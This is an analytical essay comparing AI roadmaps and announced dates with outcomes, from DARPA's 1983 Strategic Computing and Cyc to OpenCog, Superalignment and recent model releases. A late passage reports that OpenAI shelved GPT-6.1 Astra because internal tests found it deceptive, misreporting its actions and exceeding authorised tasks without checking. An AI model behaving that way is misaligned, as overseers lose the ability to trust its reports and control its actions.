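DARPA's next large AI programme had more dates, partly for political reasons. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted to develop better computing technology and let people find uses for it. He thought it foolish to promise particular machines when research was so uncertain. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought he needed something more concrete to win money from Washington. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, quoted by Good Science Project, summarise his view of any such goal as "there has to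 be a target date".

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (October 1983) announced a programme of the same name. The agency spent more than $1 billion on it over the next ten years, according to War on the Rocks. The plan centred on three applications: a driverless scouting vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a planning system for the Navy.

To set the vehicle's schedule, Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager who helped define the applications, and his colleague Ronald Ohlander asked experienced computer-vision researchers what it could achieve and by when. Kelly found their answers far too conservative and "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and the two sides compromised. Ohlander still considered the vehicle "a real stretch".

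### The vehicle's yearly speeds

*Historical Perspective*, a National Academies Press review of driverless ground vehicles, gives the speeds in the 1983 plan and the speeds the vehicle reached. Good Science Project dates some of these results about a year earlier.

| Goal in the 1983 plan | Result (National Academies Press) | Result (Good Science Project) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h on roads in 1985 | 3 km/h in 1985, 10 km/h in 1986 | Passed a 10 km/h road test in November 1985 |
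| Avoid fixed obstacles on roads in 1986 | Avoided obstacles in 1987, when its top speed was 20 km/h | 20 km/h in 1986, on a track with some obstacles |
| 5 km/h off roads in 1987 | 3.5–5 km/h, from August 1987 | First extended cross-country drive in summer 1987, no speed given |
| 10 km/h off roads by 1989 | Not reported for this vehicle | DARPA cancelled the vehicle in April 1988 |
| 80 km/h on roads by 1990 | Not reported for this vehicle | DARPA cancelled the vehicle in April 1988 |

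The vehicle met its first road goal either on time or a year late, depending on which set of dates is used, and was still far from 80 km/h. If the road goal had risen by the same amount each year from 1985 to 1990, it would have reached 38 km/h in 1987, nearly twice the vehicle's top speed. Meeting the first milestone on such a roadmap therefore shows only that a company can do the easiest part.

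The planners had also counted on much faster computers. They estimated that the vehicle would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, when typical machines managed 30 or 40 million. According to National Academies Press, computers could run about 100 million by the end of the vehicle programme, between a hundredth and a thousandth of what the planners thought it needed.

### Driving for the demonstration

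Martin Marietta, the aerospace company that built the vehicle, had to show its progress in public. In late 1984 DARPA moved the first demonstration up by six months, to May 1985, and Martin Marietta relied on parts it could get working quickly. The vehicle covered about 1,000 metres in 1,000 seconds, and its vision system steered for 85% of the way. For the rest, it followed a path from its stored model of the road, partly because it was moving faster than it could process images.

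Later demonstrations took up more and more of the company's time. Preparations could begin six months ahead, and its engineers ran 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration. The vision software worked poorly in shadows and when the light or road surface changed, and each fix tended to cause a new problem. One program for avoiding obstacles worked on the demonstration roads but failed in a parking lot.

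The cross-country results also need caution. National Academies Press notes that the researchers chose routes without obstacles too small for the vehicle to detect. Even on these routes, the vehicle completed only about 75% of its runs. The reported speeds were reached on favourable ground, but an Army scout would have to drive wherever the enemy might be.

After a demonstration in November 1987, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin Marietta's efforts but called the programme "too much demo-driven". He said the company spent much of its effort looking for existing techniques that would get it through the next demonstration, instead of using the new ones DARPA was paying researchers to develop. *Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002) titles one part of its history of the vehicle "The Tyranny of the Demonstration".

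On the panel's advice, DARPA quietly dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed for researchers, but few of them wanted to use it. The first phase had cost over $13 million. DARPA had intended the vehicle for the Army, but the Army had never asked for one or agreed to help pay for its early development. One officer complained that it would be an easy target because it was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency.

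### The 80 km/h goal without the milestones

Another team, at Carnegie Mellon, came close to the 1990 road goal. In 1985 Ohlander began to suspect that Martin Marietta was too busy with its contract milestones to try the newest vision research. He arranged for Carnegie Mellon to build a separate test vehicle, NavLab, and set aside $1.2 million for the first two vehicles. The university had no yearly speed targets, so it could test accurate but very slow methods and wait for faster computers.

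A graduate student there, Dean Pomerleau, then built ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer from examples of a person driving. National Academies Press reports that ALVINN raised road speeds to over 80 km/h in 1991, a year after the date in the plan. Measured from 1983, that is eight years instead of the planned seven, an overrun ratio of 1.1.

ALVINN only followed roads, which was just part of what DARPA had wanted the vehicle to do. It also depended on a technique that most vision researchers had ignored for nearly 20 years. The planners were almost right about the speed and the date, but they could not have scheduled the steps that led to this result. Their accuracy may have been luck. A German team had already reached 100 km/h on the autobahn in the 1980s, so 80 km/h on a good road was a less ambitious target than the plan suggested. The German system was highly tuned, did not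 avoid obstacles, and could be confused by puddles.

The comparison between Martin Marietta and Carnegie Mellon is weak evidence that DARPA should have set no demonstration dates, because it covers only one company and one unusually capable university that knew much more about computer vision. Martin Marietta's public demonstrations also exposed problems, such as the effect of shadows, that researchers working from stored pictures might have missed for longer.

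### Pilots and admirals

Strategic Computing's other two applications ended very differently, even though both relied on expert systems, programs that apply rules written with the help of specialists.

The pilot's assistant did well in its early demonstrations. In a simulator in March 1988, Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve, revised a mission plan and advised the pilot on evading an attack. It took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of computing, but nobody considered it behind schedule because the planners expected computers to become fast enough in time. After the demonstration, the Air Force hoped to have the system flying missions within three years.

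By about 1991 it was clear that this would not happen. Computers had improved as expected, but the assistant still couldn't recognise certain manoeuvres or predict where the aircraft would end up after them. Two of the Air Force staff in charge, Sheila Banks and Carl Lizza, wrote that year that the project "often needed nonexistent technology". The demonstrations had shown that the idea worked in a simulator, but the Air Force had overestimated how much of the work was done by that point.

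The Navy's system reached its users quickly. DARPA installed computers at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor in 1985 and gave them the same data as the real command centre. Experienced officers tested each version and told the developers what to change. By 1987 the system could do some tasks in 90 minutes instead of 15 hours, and its first component was in regular use. Crews also came to like the version for individual ships, although in 1986 it still could not work in real time.

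The Navy's project had two advantages over the vehicle. Its customer wanted it, and it mostly automated planning that officers could already do and explain, whereas the vehicle's designers had to solve vision problems that nobody had solved before. GAO and the RAND researchers likewise found that weapons projects had fewer surprises when they relied on proven technology.

The programme's language research also shows how long an ambitious target can take to reach. DARPA's 1983 plan called for a system that understood 10,000 spoken words in an office, the same vocabulary size that Newell's group had rejected as a goal for 1973. By 1986, a system for the Navy project had a vocabulary of almost 5,000 words. Good Science Project reports that DARPA never needed to lower the 10,000-word goal, but gives no date for when it was reached.

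Some of this failure was an accepted risk. The overall goal of *Strategic Computing* was to give the United States a broad range of machine intelligence technology and to demonstrate applications. Kelly saw the vehicle as a way to advance vision research, and it did give researchers problems to solve. Judged by that aim, the vehicle did better than its cancellation suggests. But almost any failed project teaches something, so a planner who wants credit for advancing research should say beforehand which advances would count.

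The 1983 plan's original military goal took far longer to reach than the plan allowed. In 2026, more than 40 years later, DARPA reported its own assessment that software from its RACER programme could drive suitably equipped vehicles across difficult ground at useful military speeds, without GPS or a route mapped in advance.

### China's 2017 plan

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its plan for AI in July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) sets out three steps:

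| Year | Position in AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major theoretical breakthroughs, some technologies world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

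The translators call the plan "aspirational", so its goals are best read as targets. Headlines can make them sound bolder, as with OpenAI's dates. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) puts the final goal five years too early in its title, although the article gives the steps correctly.

Whether China met its 2025 targets for the sizes of its AI industries depends on what counts as AI, even though these targets look like the easiest to check. Suppose a phone company earns 50 billion yuan, of which 1 billion comes from speech software. A statistician who counts all 50 billion towards the core industry will find that China reached 400 billion yuan much sooner than one who counts only the 1 billion.

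The starting point was also unclear. Caixin Global reports that the plan gave no figure for 2017, and cites an estimate of 15.2 billion yuan from iiMedia Research, a market-research firm. From that base, the core industry would have had to more than double every year to reach 150 billion yuan in 2020, then grow by only about 22% a year to meet the 2025 target and 20% a year to meet the 2030 target. Either the planners expected a boom followed by a decade of much slower growth, or they defined the industry more broadly than iiMedia did, in which case the 2020 target required less than a tenfold increase.

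Some of the other targets for 2025 were easy to meet. The plan called for "some technologies and applications" to be world-leading by then, but it also claimed that China already led the world in voice and visual recognition, so by the plan's own account China had met that part of the goal eight years early. The target of "major breakthroughs in basic theories" was harder to meet, but the plan's list of steps doesn't specify how many breakthroughs China needed or who would decide what counts as one.

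The government made its nearer goals more precise. In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued an action plan for 2018–2020, which DigiChina's *Translation* describes as having some concrete metrics for progress. These goals concern particular technologies, so an outsider can learn more from them than from the size of an industry.

Even a precise figure for the industry's size would not be enough to judge whether China's plan worked, because Chinese companies would have built and sold some AI products without it. Measuring the plan's effect would require an estimate of how the industry would have grown otherwise. An industry can also grow large by selling applications of other countries' research, so its size does not show whether China has become the main centre of AI innovation, which is the plan's goal for 2030.

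### Specification, date and purpose

These programmes suggest two reasons to discount a roadmap's milestones. An AI company could meet a precise goal for an automated researcher, as Carnegie Mellon did for speech, with a system that handles tidy test problems but is too slow or fragile to help real scientists. It could also pass several early milestones, as Martin Marietta did, without getting much closer to the last one. It would be stronger evidence of progress if the people who need the system were already using it in their own work, as the Navy was at Pearl Harbor.

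The table scores Strategic Computing's applications separately because their results differed widely. The last column involves the most judgement, since most planners had more than one purpose.

| Programme | Met the specification? | Met the date? | Achieved the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Understanding Research | Yes, with one of four systems | Yes, in 1976 | Partly. Harpy showed that the task was possible, but was too slow and restricted for ordinary use |
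| Fifth Generation | Largely. ICOT built its prototype, and Shapiro judged that it had reached its technological goals | Roughly. The prototype was ready after about ten years | Partly. Logic programming proved practical, but not clearly superior or commercially successful |
| Strategic Computing: vehicle | Only the early goals | Disputed for 1985. DARPA cancelled the project before the 1989 and 1990 goals fell due | No for the Army, partly for research |
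| Strategic Computing: pilot's assistant | In simulator demonstrations only | On schedule in 1988, but not ready to fly about three years later, as the Air Force had hoped | No for pilots, partly for research |
| Strategic Computing: naval planning | Yes for the main planning tasks | Yes, in use within five years | Yes |
| China's plan: 2020 and 2025 steps | Depends on what counts as the AI industry and as a breakthrough | Depends on the same definitions | Unclear, because industry size is a poor measure of scientific leadership |
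| China's plan: 2030 step | Not yet due | Not yet due | Not yet due |

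## What became of dated plans to build human-level AI?

Most plans to build human-level AI by a set date have run into trouble early. Of five such plans announced between 1955 and 2023, none has achieved its goal on schedule, although one deadline, in mid-2027, has yet to pass. These plans aimed at general intelligence itself, or at a problem of similar size, whereas DARPA and Japan's ICOT had worked on parts of intelligence, such as speech and logic.

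### Dartmouth, 1956

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) suggested that ten people study artificial intelligence for two months in the summer of 1956. Their plan, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, gave the field its name. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully selected group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these goals in a single summer.

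They weren't promising human-level AI by September. "Significant advance" is also so vague that almost any useful program would count.

John McCarthy, the Dartmouth mathematician who had the idea, recalls in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that the group carried out little of the plan. He writes that some invitees never came and that almost all the others stayed only for short periods, which did not all overlap. They did no real joint work and wrote no report. Those who already worked on AI mostly carried on with their own approaches, and those who worked on other problems didn't switch.

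The cause was mainly poor organisation. McCarthy had asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 and received $7,500, but he didn't believe the group spent even that. The money arrived in December, when most researchers already had summer plans. In hindsight, he thought they should have aimed for 1957. He was writing from memory without checking documents, so some details may be wrong.

Only two groups brought results from working programs. Allen Newell, who later led the group that set DARPA's speech goals, had written a logic program with Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that learned to play checkers. Either could generously be called a significant advance, but both projects had started before the summer.

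The ideas that did come out of the meeting took years to develop. Marvin Minsky proposed geometry as a good subject for a reasoning program, and by 1959 IBM had a program that proved geometry theorems. McCarthy picked up a programming technique from Newell's team and used it in Lisp, a language he began in 1958.

McCarthy and colleagues conceded that computers might be too slow to imitate much of the brain, but they thought the major obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs. That belief makes progress seem to depend on bringing the right people together, which is easy to schedule. Today's leading AI systems also need far more computing power than any summer meeting could have supplied.

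### Cyc's ten years

Doug Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give computers common sense. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) illustrates the problem with a short story in which Napoleon dies on St Helena and Wellington is saddened. Readers can tell that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about his death. A computer can't work this out unless it knows, for example, that people react only to events they are aware of.

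The researchers believed that machine learning and language programs had failed to scale up because they lacked this kind of knowledge. They planned to enter it by hand over about a decade.

Part of the estimate came from the size of a one-volume encyclopedia, which typically had about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. At one paragraph a day, entering them all would take 30,000 working days, or about 150 person-years. Fifteen people could do that in ten years.

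This calculation assumed that articles would need fewer new common-sense entries as the work went on. In autumn 1985 the average article needed dozens. Lenat and colleagues guessed that after a few thousand articles, this would fall to one new entry for every ten articles. At that rate, 30,000 articles would need about 3,000 entries, compared with 720,000 at two dozen per article.

The researchers were unusually clear about what would count as failure. If they still couldn't enter at least one example of each of about 400 kinds of article after a few years, they would rethink the whole project. If they weren't close to finishing the encyclopedia after roughly a decade, they would do some "serious replanning". These were stage gates, although the researchers would be judging their own work.

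In a midterm report titled *CYC*, project leaders Lenat and Guha (1990) argued that the work might still finish on time, after another five years. Lenat's 1995 article, also titled *CYC*, reports that the project had taken about a hundred person-years and that people had entered about a million common-sense facts by hand.

But the project did not end in 1995. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc was "now being commercialized", after so long in development that it had often seemed it might never reach the market. Counting from 1985 to 2016, the project took about three times as long as planned. This figure is rough, because commercialization doesn't mean the knowledge base was finished.

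The cause was probably scientific. Lenat and colleagues had expected the knowledge already in Cyc to make adding more easier, and hoped that Cyc might eventually read some encyclopedia articles on its own. In 2016, the people preparing Cyc for a new customer still had to interview experts and go through the customer's documents.

Cyc could make some impressive inferences. It flagged possible insider dealing by combining an organisational chart, which showed that two people had sat next to each other years earlier, with the general knowledge that people who sit together know each other. But by then most AI researchers had moved on to machine learning. Today's language models also have a great deal of general knowledge, which they learn from text. Lenat may have been right in 1985 that AI lacked such knowledge, but wrong about the best way to supply it.

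### DARPA stops after the designs

In September 2005, DARPA began a programme called Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures. A cognitive architecture is a design for how abilities such as perception, memory and reasoning fit together in one system. Researchers worked on designs in the first phase, which ran until around October 2006. In the second phase, due to start in spring 2007, they were to build agents that would operate in a virtual world. DARPA cancelled the second phase, reportedly because it seemed too ambitious.

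The stage gate let DARPA stop before paying for years of construction it no longer believed in, but it also meant nobody found out whether the designs worked.

On paper, the programme had completed its only phase, but a design is much easier to finish on time than a working agent.

### OpenCog's exact dates

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has published some of the most detailed timetables for AGI. He worked on AGI at two companies, Webmind and Novamente, before helping to start the open-source project OpenCog in 2008.

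OpenCog's *RoadmapDetail* covers 2009 to 2011 in two phases. In Phase 1, the team would build a virtual-world character that could hold a simple conversation about its surroundings. For example, if someone hid a ball under a cup before Bob arrived, the character should understand that Bob doesn't know where the ball is. In Phase 2, the character would carry out more complex tasks, such as using blocks to act out a game of catch, and would have roughly the common sense of a young child.

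The planners wrote that they already had all the ingredients for Phase 1 and that it was now "just" (their quotation marks) a matter of extending, tuning and combining them. Their work plan divided each phase into three six-month steps, which suggests that Phase 1 should have ended in about mid-2010.

OpenCog's *Roadmap* (2011) set new dates to the day. The team would demonstrate a character that learned from a human player by 15 July 2011, have one that played hide-and-seek by 1 March 2012, and release version 1.0 on 31 December 2012. A separate long-range roadmap from OpenCog continued to AGI and beyond:

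| Years | Main goals |
|---|---|
| 2011–2012 | Game characters with "toddler-level" intelligence |
| 2013–2014 | A complete early version of an AGI mind, able to control robots |
| 2015–2016 | Agents that pick up language and knowledge from people |
| 2017–2018 | An artificial scientist that runs a small biology laboratory on its own, and a household robot |
| 2019–2021 | Human-level AGI |
| 2021–2023 | Advanced self-improvement |

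OpenCog very probably missed Phase 1 of its 2009 plan. The team had planned to write rules for reasoning about space and time in the first six months, but the 2011 roadmap still listed completing the rules about time as work for March 2012. The later task may have been more demanding, because it called for the full range of such rules. Simple conversation about the character's surroundings, the main point of Phase 1, was still a goal for 2011–2012.

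The later phases went no better. In 2014, when OpenCog was supposed to have a complete early AGI mind, Goertzel and Yu's *From here to AGI* described complex AGI designs in general as "partially implemented and inadequately tested". They published another roadmap with that paper. OpenCog did not produce a human-level AGI in the years 2019 to 2021.

The exact dates made the plan look more certain than its authors thought it was. The long-range roadmap warned that the schedule assumed the underlying ideas were at least approximately correct, and might become much longer if they weren't. In OpenCog's early days, Goertzel said it was reasonably likely that his design could lead to human-level AGI in 3–10 years, but added that he would consider the work about equally worthwhile if he were wrong by a factor of five, which would make it 15–50 years.

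### Superalignment's ten months

OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on a different problem, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In July 2023, OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical challenges in four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, gave the deadline as mid-2027 in episode 24 of the podcast AXRP (2023).

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, about ten months into its 48-month plan, so nobody can say whether four years would have been enough.

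OpenAI had pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received it.

The pledge was less generous and less precise than it sounded. It covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, not what it acquired later. If OpenAI's total had then tripled, the pledge would have been less than 7% of it. The pledge was also spread over four years, so OpenAI could have argued that most of the computing power would come later. And it was for "solving the problem" rather than for this team specifically, so OpenAI could have argued that work by other teams counted. A pledge of a certain number of chips to a named team by a certain month would have been much easier to check.

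### "We never got the money"

A planner who misses a date can say that it assumed funding that never came. Goertzel has said that, as far as he could recall, all his predictions about his own AGI work assumed adequate funding, which Novamente and OpenCog had not received. He thought $10 million a year for a decade would be ample, and that with care and some luck $1.5 million a year might produce "amazing results" in as little as three years.

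This explains some of OpenCog's delays but probably not all of them. The 2011 roadmap said that most of its milestones should be achievable with existing funds. The exceptions were mainly in computer vision and language, where the project hoped to hire people after a fundraising drive. According to LittleSis, an online database, a Hong Kong grant later paid for six programmers to work on OpenCog in 2013–2014, although the grant's purpose was to make toy robots that could learn and show personality. Webmind had been well funded for a short time, by Goertzel's account, and at times had more than 40 researchers and developers.

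The reply fits Superalignment best, because OpenAI made a specific promise and reportedly didn't keep it. The company had enough computing power to keep it, so the problem was how it chose to use that power. This could happen to any roadmap at a company that sells products, since the company can use the same chips to serve customers or train the next model.

| Plan | First clear failure | Main cause | Does a lack of promised funding explain it? |
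|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth | The two months of joint work in 1956 | Organisation | Only partly. The group received half of what it asked for, but apparently didn't spend it all |
| Cyc | Finishing in about a decade | Probably science | Probably not. The work continued for decades |
| DARPA's cognitive architectures | The building phase, due in spring 2007 | DARPA changed its mind about the goal | No. DARPA stopped paying because it doubted the plan |
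| OpenCog | The talking character, due around 2010 | Probably both science and money | Partly, but the planners had hoped for more money, not been promised it |
| Superalignment | The team closed before its deadline | Organisation and company priorities | Largely, if Fortune's sources are right |

Even where the reply is fair, it doesn't make the date more useful to outsiders. Suppose a planner has a 50% chance of building AGI by 2035 if she gets $100 million, and almost no chance otherwise. If she has a 40% chance of getting the money, her chance of building AGI by 2035 is about 20%. Her forecast may be reasonable, but anyone who quotes the date without the funding condition makes AGI by 2035 sound more than twice as likely as it is.

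Lack of money may not be the only reason Goertzel's plan failed. Cyc reportedly cost about $200 million over its lifetime, twice what Goertzel considered ample, and did not lead to human-level AI. His design was very different from Cyc's, though, so the comparison doesn't show that he was wrong about the money.

### A roadmap with no dates

Goertzel also helped to write a roadmap that set no dates, so it couldn't fall behind schedule. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) grew out of a workshop in Knoxville, Tennessee, in October 2009 and describes what an AGI should be able to do.

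They also decided against putting abilities in a fixed order, because that would have favoured one group of researchers over another. They listed 14 areas of competence, including memory, planning and social interaction, and noted that researchers tackle these in very different orders. Those who build robots that learn like children often start with perception and movement, while those who work with logic tend to start with language and reasoning.

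The researchers instead placed seven scenarios on a map of human development, from infancy to adulthood. In one, an AI has to learn video games its developers have never seen. In another, a robot has to enter a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee, which the researchers thought a ten-year-old could do in most homes after about a week of practice.

Leaving the order open looks sensible in hindsight. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, so a roadmap that required good memory before advanced reasoning would have put it near the beginning.

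Adams and colleagues suggest measuring progress by how many areas a system has covered. If it did well on tests of half the areas, in several scenarios, its developers could claim very substantial progress. If it did well on 90%, they could say they had almost reached human-level AI.

Turning these percentages into dates would be risky because the last 10% might take longer than the other 90%, just as the later speeds proved much harder for DARPA's driverless vehicle. Adams and colleagues say their roadmap gives no rigorous measure of how far there is to go. They also warn that a developer could pass a long list of tests by bundling narrow programs, one for each task. To make this harder, they recommend testing systems on broad groups of tasks in settings that nobody has chosen in advance, such as any preschool rather than a particular one.

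Researchers can use a roadmap like this to compare their systems, but it can't be used to work out when a government needs a law ready or when an investor should expect a product.

### What five failures are worth

Five well-known plans are a small and unsystematic sample. A fuller sample would include attempts to simulate the brain, such as Europe's Human Brain Project, and many obscure plans that left few records. The causes are also uncertain, because much of the evidence comes from the planners themselves.

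We could not learn much even from five plans chosen at random. If plans like these succeeded 30% of the time, all five would still fail about one time in six.

Using past AGI deadlines to judge a new one also has a problem, because until someone builds AGI, every plan to build it by an earlier date has to fail. Even if Greg Brockman is right that OpenAI had reached AGI by September 2026, OpenCog's deadline of 2021 had already passed. A success rate of zero shows that AGI is difficult, but the rate would be zero whether or not the next attempt was going to succeed, as it was for powered flight before 1903.

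The nearer milestones are better evidence because planners could have met them without building AGI. Ten people could have spent two months together at Dartmouth, and OpenAI could have given its team the computing power. Neither required a scientific breakthrough, so a forecaster who considers only whether the science will work will probably underestimate delays.

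## Do AI companies deliver on the dates they announce?

AI companies often meet the dates they announce a few weeks or months ahead, but they have done badly with dates more than a year away. Of the ten announced dates below that have passed, companies met four and missed five. The tenth was for Waymo's driverless taxi service, which opened on time but with a safety driver in the car.

Most of these announcements are about products that customers can use, so outsiders can usually tell whether the products arrived. It was much harder to tell whether the plans for human-level AI had been met.

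### The record since 2016

The table includes an announcement if a company or its chief executive named a product or service and gave a date or period for it. Delays are counted from the last day of that period, which favours the company. For example, a model promised for June isn't late until July.

GPT-6.1 Astra's October date comes from press reports rather than an announcement by OpenAI. The table includes the model as an exception because it is the clearest recent case of a company holding back a model for safety reasons.

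| Promise | Announced | Date given | What happened | Slip in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | October 2016 | End of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip in 2017 or for years afterwards | Several years at least |
| Waymo offers the public driverless rides | Early 2018 | End of 2018 | Service opened in December 2018 with safety drivers, and the general public got driverless rides in October 2020 | 0 with safety drivers, 21 without |
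| More than a million Tesla robotaxis | April 2019 | End of 2020 | Service began in June 2025 with human monitors and in January 2026 without them, using far fewer cars | 54 with monitors, 61 without, over 70 for a million cars |
| OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models | April 2025 | "A couple of weeks" | Released 12 days later | 0 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | April 2025 | "A few months" | Released in August 2025 | 0 |
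| OpenAI's open-weight model | Spring 2025 | Summer 2025 | Released in August 2025, after two postponements | 0 |
| xAI's Grok 5 | August 2025 | End of 2025 | Still unreleased on 10 November 2026 | Over 10 |
| Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro | May 2026 | June 2026 | Google dropped it | Never released |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported in September 2026 | October 2026 | OpenAI shelved it and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November | Never released; successor about half a month late |
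| Tesla robotaxis in San Antonio | November 2026 | 9 November 2026 | In service by 12 November | 0, or a few days |
| Tesla's Cybercab in Miami | December 2026 | 10 December 2026 | Not due as of early December | Open |
| Tesla owners' cars drive unsupervised | October 2026 | April to June 2027 | Not due | Open |

### Tesla and Waymo

In October 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the wheel. In April 2019 he told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Most would be cars that customers already owned, which Tesla would turn into taxis with a software update.

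Tesla opened its first paid service in Austin in June 2025, with a few cars and a human monitor in each. It removed the monitors in January 2026, according to Mynet's *Tesla'dan sürücüsüz ulaşımda yeni adım! Bir şehir daha eklendi* (2026). A driverless service therefore arrived about five years after the end of 2020.

Tesla is still far short of a million autonomous cars. In November 2026 it had 1,303 in Texas, its main market, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala. Its fleets elsewhere were much smaller, and Mynet counted five robotaxis in Miami.

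UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026) reports a new date for the part of the promise about customers' own cars, which Tesla may let drive without supervision in the second quarter of 2027. The offer is also narrower than before, because owners will have to add their cars to a network that Tesla manages, and the cars will drive themselves only where Tesla's robotaxis already operate.

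Tesla has told people who bought its self-driving package for cars with its HW3 computer, introduced in 2019, that the hardware can't support unsupervised driving. It has not announced a clear plan to upgrade those cars. If Tesla meets the 2027 date, it will be up to six and a half years late, and many of the cars Musk had in mind in 2019 will still need a driver.

Tesla's mileage figures also make the progress of its robotaxi service hard to judge. The company said the cars had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September 2026. Two months later it claimed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the second figure might include supervised driving or testing. If both figures count the same thing, the cars drove about four times as far in those two months as in all the time before. A quickly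 growing fleet could do that, but counting more kinds of driving could also explain the jump.

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, also missed its first date for driverless rides, but by less. In early 2018 it said the public could ride in its driverless cars around Phoenix that year. The paid service it opened that December still had safety drivers. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in October 2020, 21 months late. By December 2026 its cars had driven more than 200 million miles autonomously.

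Waymo had promised much less, which probably explains part of the difference. A company operating in one group of suburbs can map every street and choose where its cars go, whereas Musk's million cars would have had to drive wherever their owners lived.

A service that opens on time can still be suspended later. Waymo stopped operating in San Antonio for about five months after some of its cars drove into flooded roads and got stuck, and resumed in September 2026.

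### Models that weren't good enough

In May 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said of the company's next leading model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, "Give us until next month to get it to you". Google was already using the model internally and had released a smaller, cheaper one, Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to TIC's en la Web's *Google prometió Gemini 3.5 Pro para junio* (2026). This looks like one of the safest promises a company can make, because the model already existed and the deadline was only about six weeks away.

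Gemini 3.5 Pro turned out to be weak at programming. Business Today's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, states that Google added more programming examples to the training data in late June. The model improved less than Google had hoped, so the company restarted the training process. Alphabet's shares fell about 4% on 16 July, during the delay.

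On 30 September Google confirmed that it no longer planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro. It announced a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, but offered it only to selected cybersecurity partners and gave no date for a public release, according to Reuters' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*.

By mid-November, less than five months after the end of June, Google had given customers a better model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. How to judge Google's record therefore depends on whether the promise was for Gemini 3.5 Pro itself or for any model at least as good.

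Grok 5 has taken longer. Musk, who also founded the AI company xAI, said in August 2025 that the model would be out by the end of the year. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 he predicted it "should exceed Opus 5.5", a model by xAI's rival Anthropic, within "2 or 3 months". If Grok 5 comes out three months after that prediction, it will be about 13 months late.

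Musk's new date is also harder to check than the old one. Anyone can see whether a model has been released by 31 December, but he didn't say which tests Grok 5 should beat Opus 5.5 on. Anthropic had introduced two newer models the day before he spoke, so Grok 5 could meet his prediction and still trail Anthropic's best.

Musk has not fully explained the delay to Grok 5, but he has described work on an intermediate version, Grok 4.8, that can take longer than expected. Some of its training examples needed a lot of cleaning, and engineers rewrote the software that runs the model and its reinforcement learning. *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*, from The News International, quotes a post in which Musk said the rewrite "took some extra time". He called the result "not yet incredible".

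### Models that needed more safety work

In 2025, OpenAI twice delayed its open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download and run on their own computers. Sam Altman postponed it indefinitely in July for further safety checks, because OpenAI couldn't withdraw the model if it discovered a danger after the release, according to Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*. OpenAI released it on 5 August, less than a month later.

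Rambler gives the original plan only as "summer". The model was on time by that standard, despite both postponements, because a three-month window leaves room for delays.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first.

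Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the Wall Street Journal did not identify the evaluations, and calls the cancelled launch a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

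Companies choose which reasons for a delay to publish, and caution usually sounds better than admitting that a competitor has a better model. But OpenAI's explanation was still unflattering, because it told customers, a day before its annual developer conference, that a model meant to work for them with less supervision had misreported its own actions.

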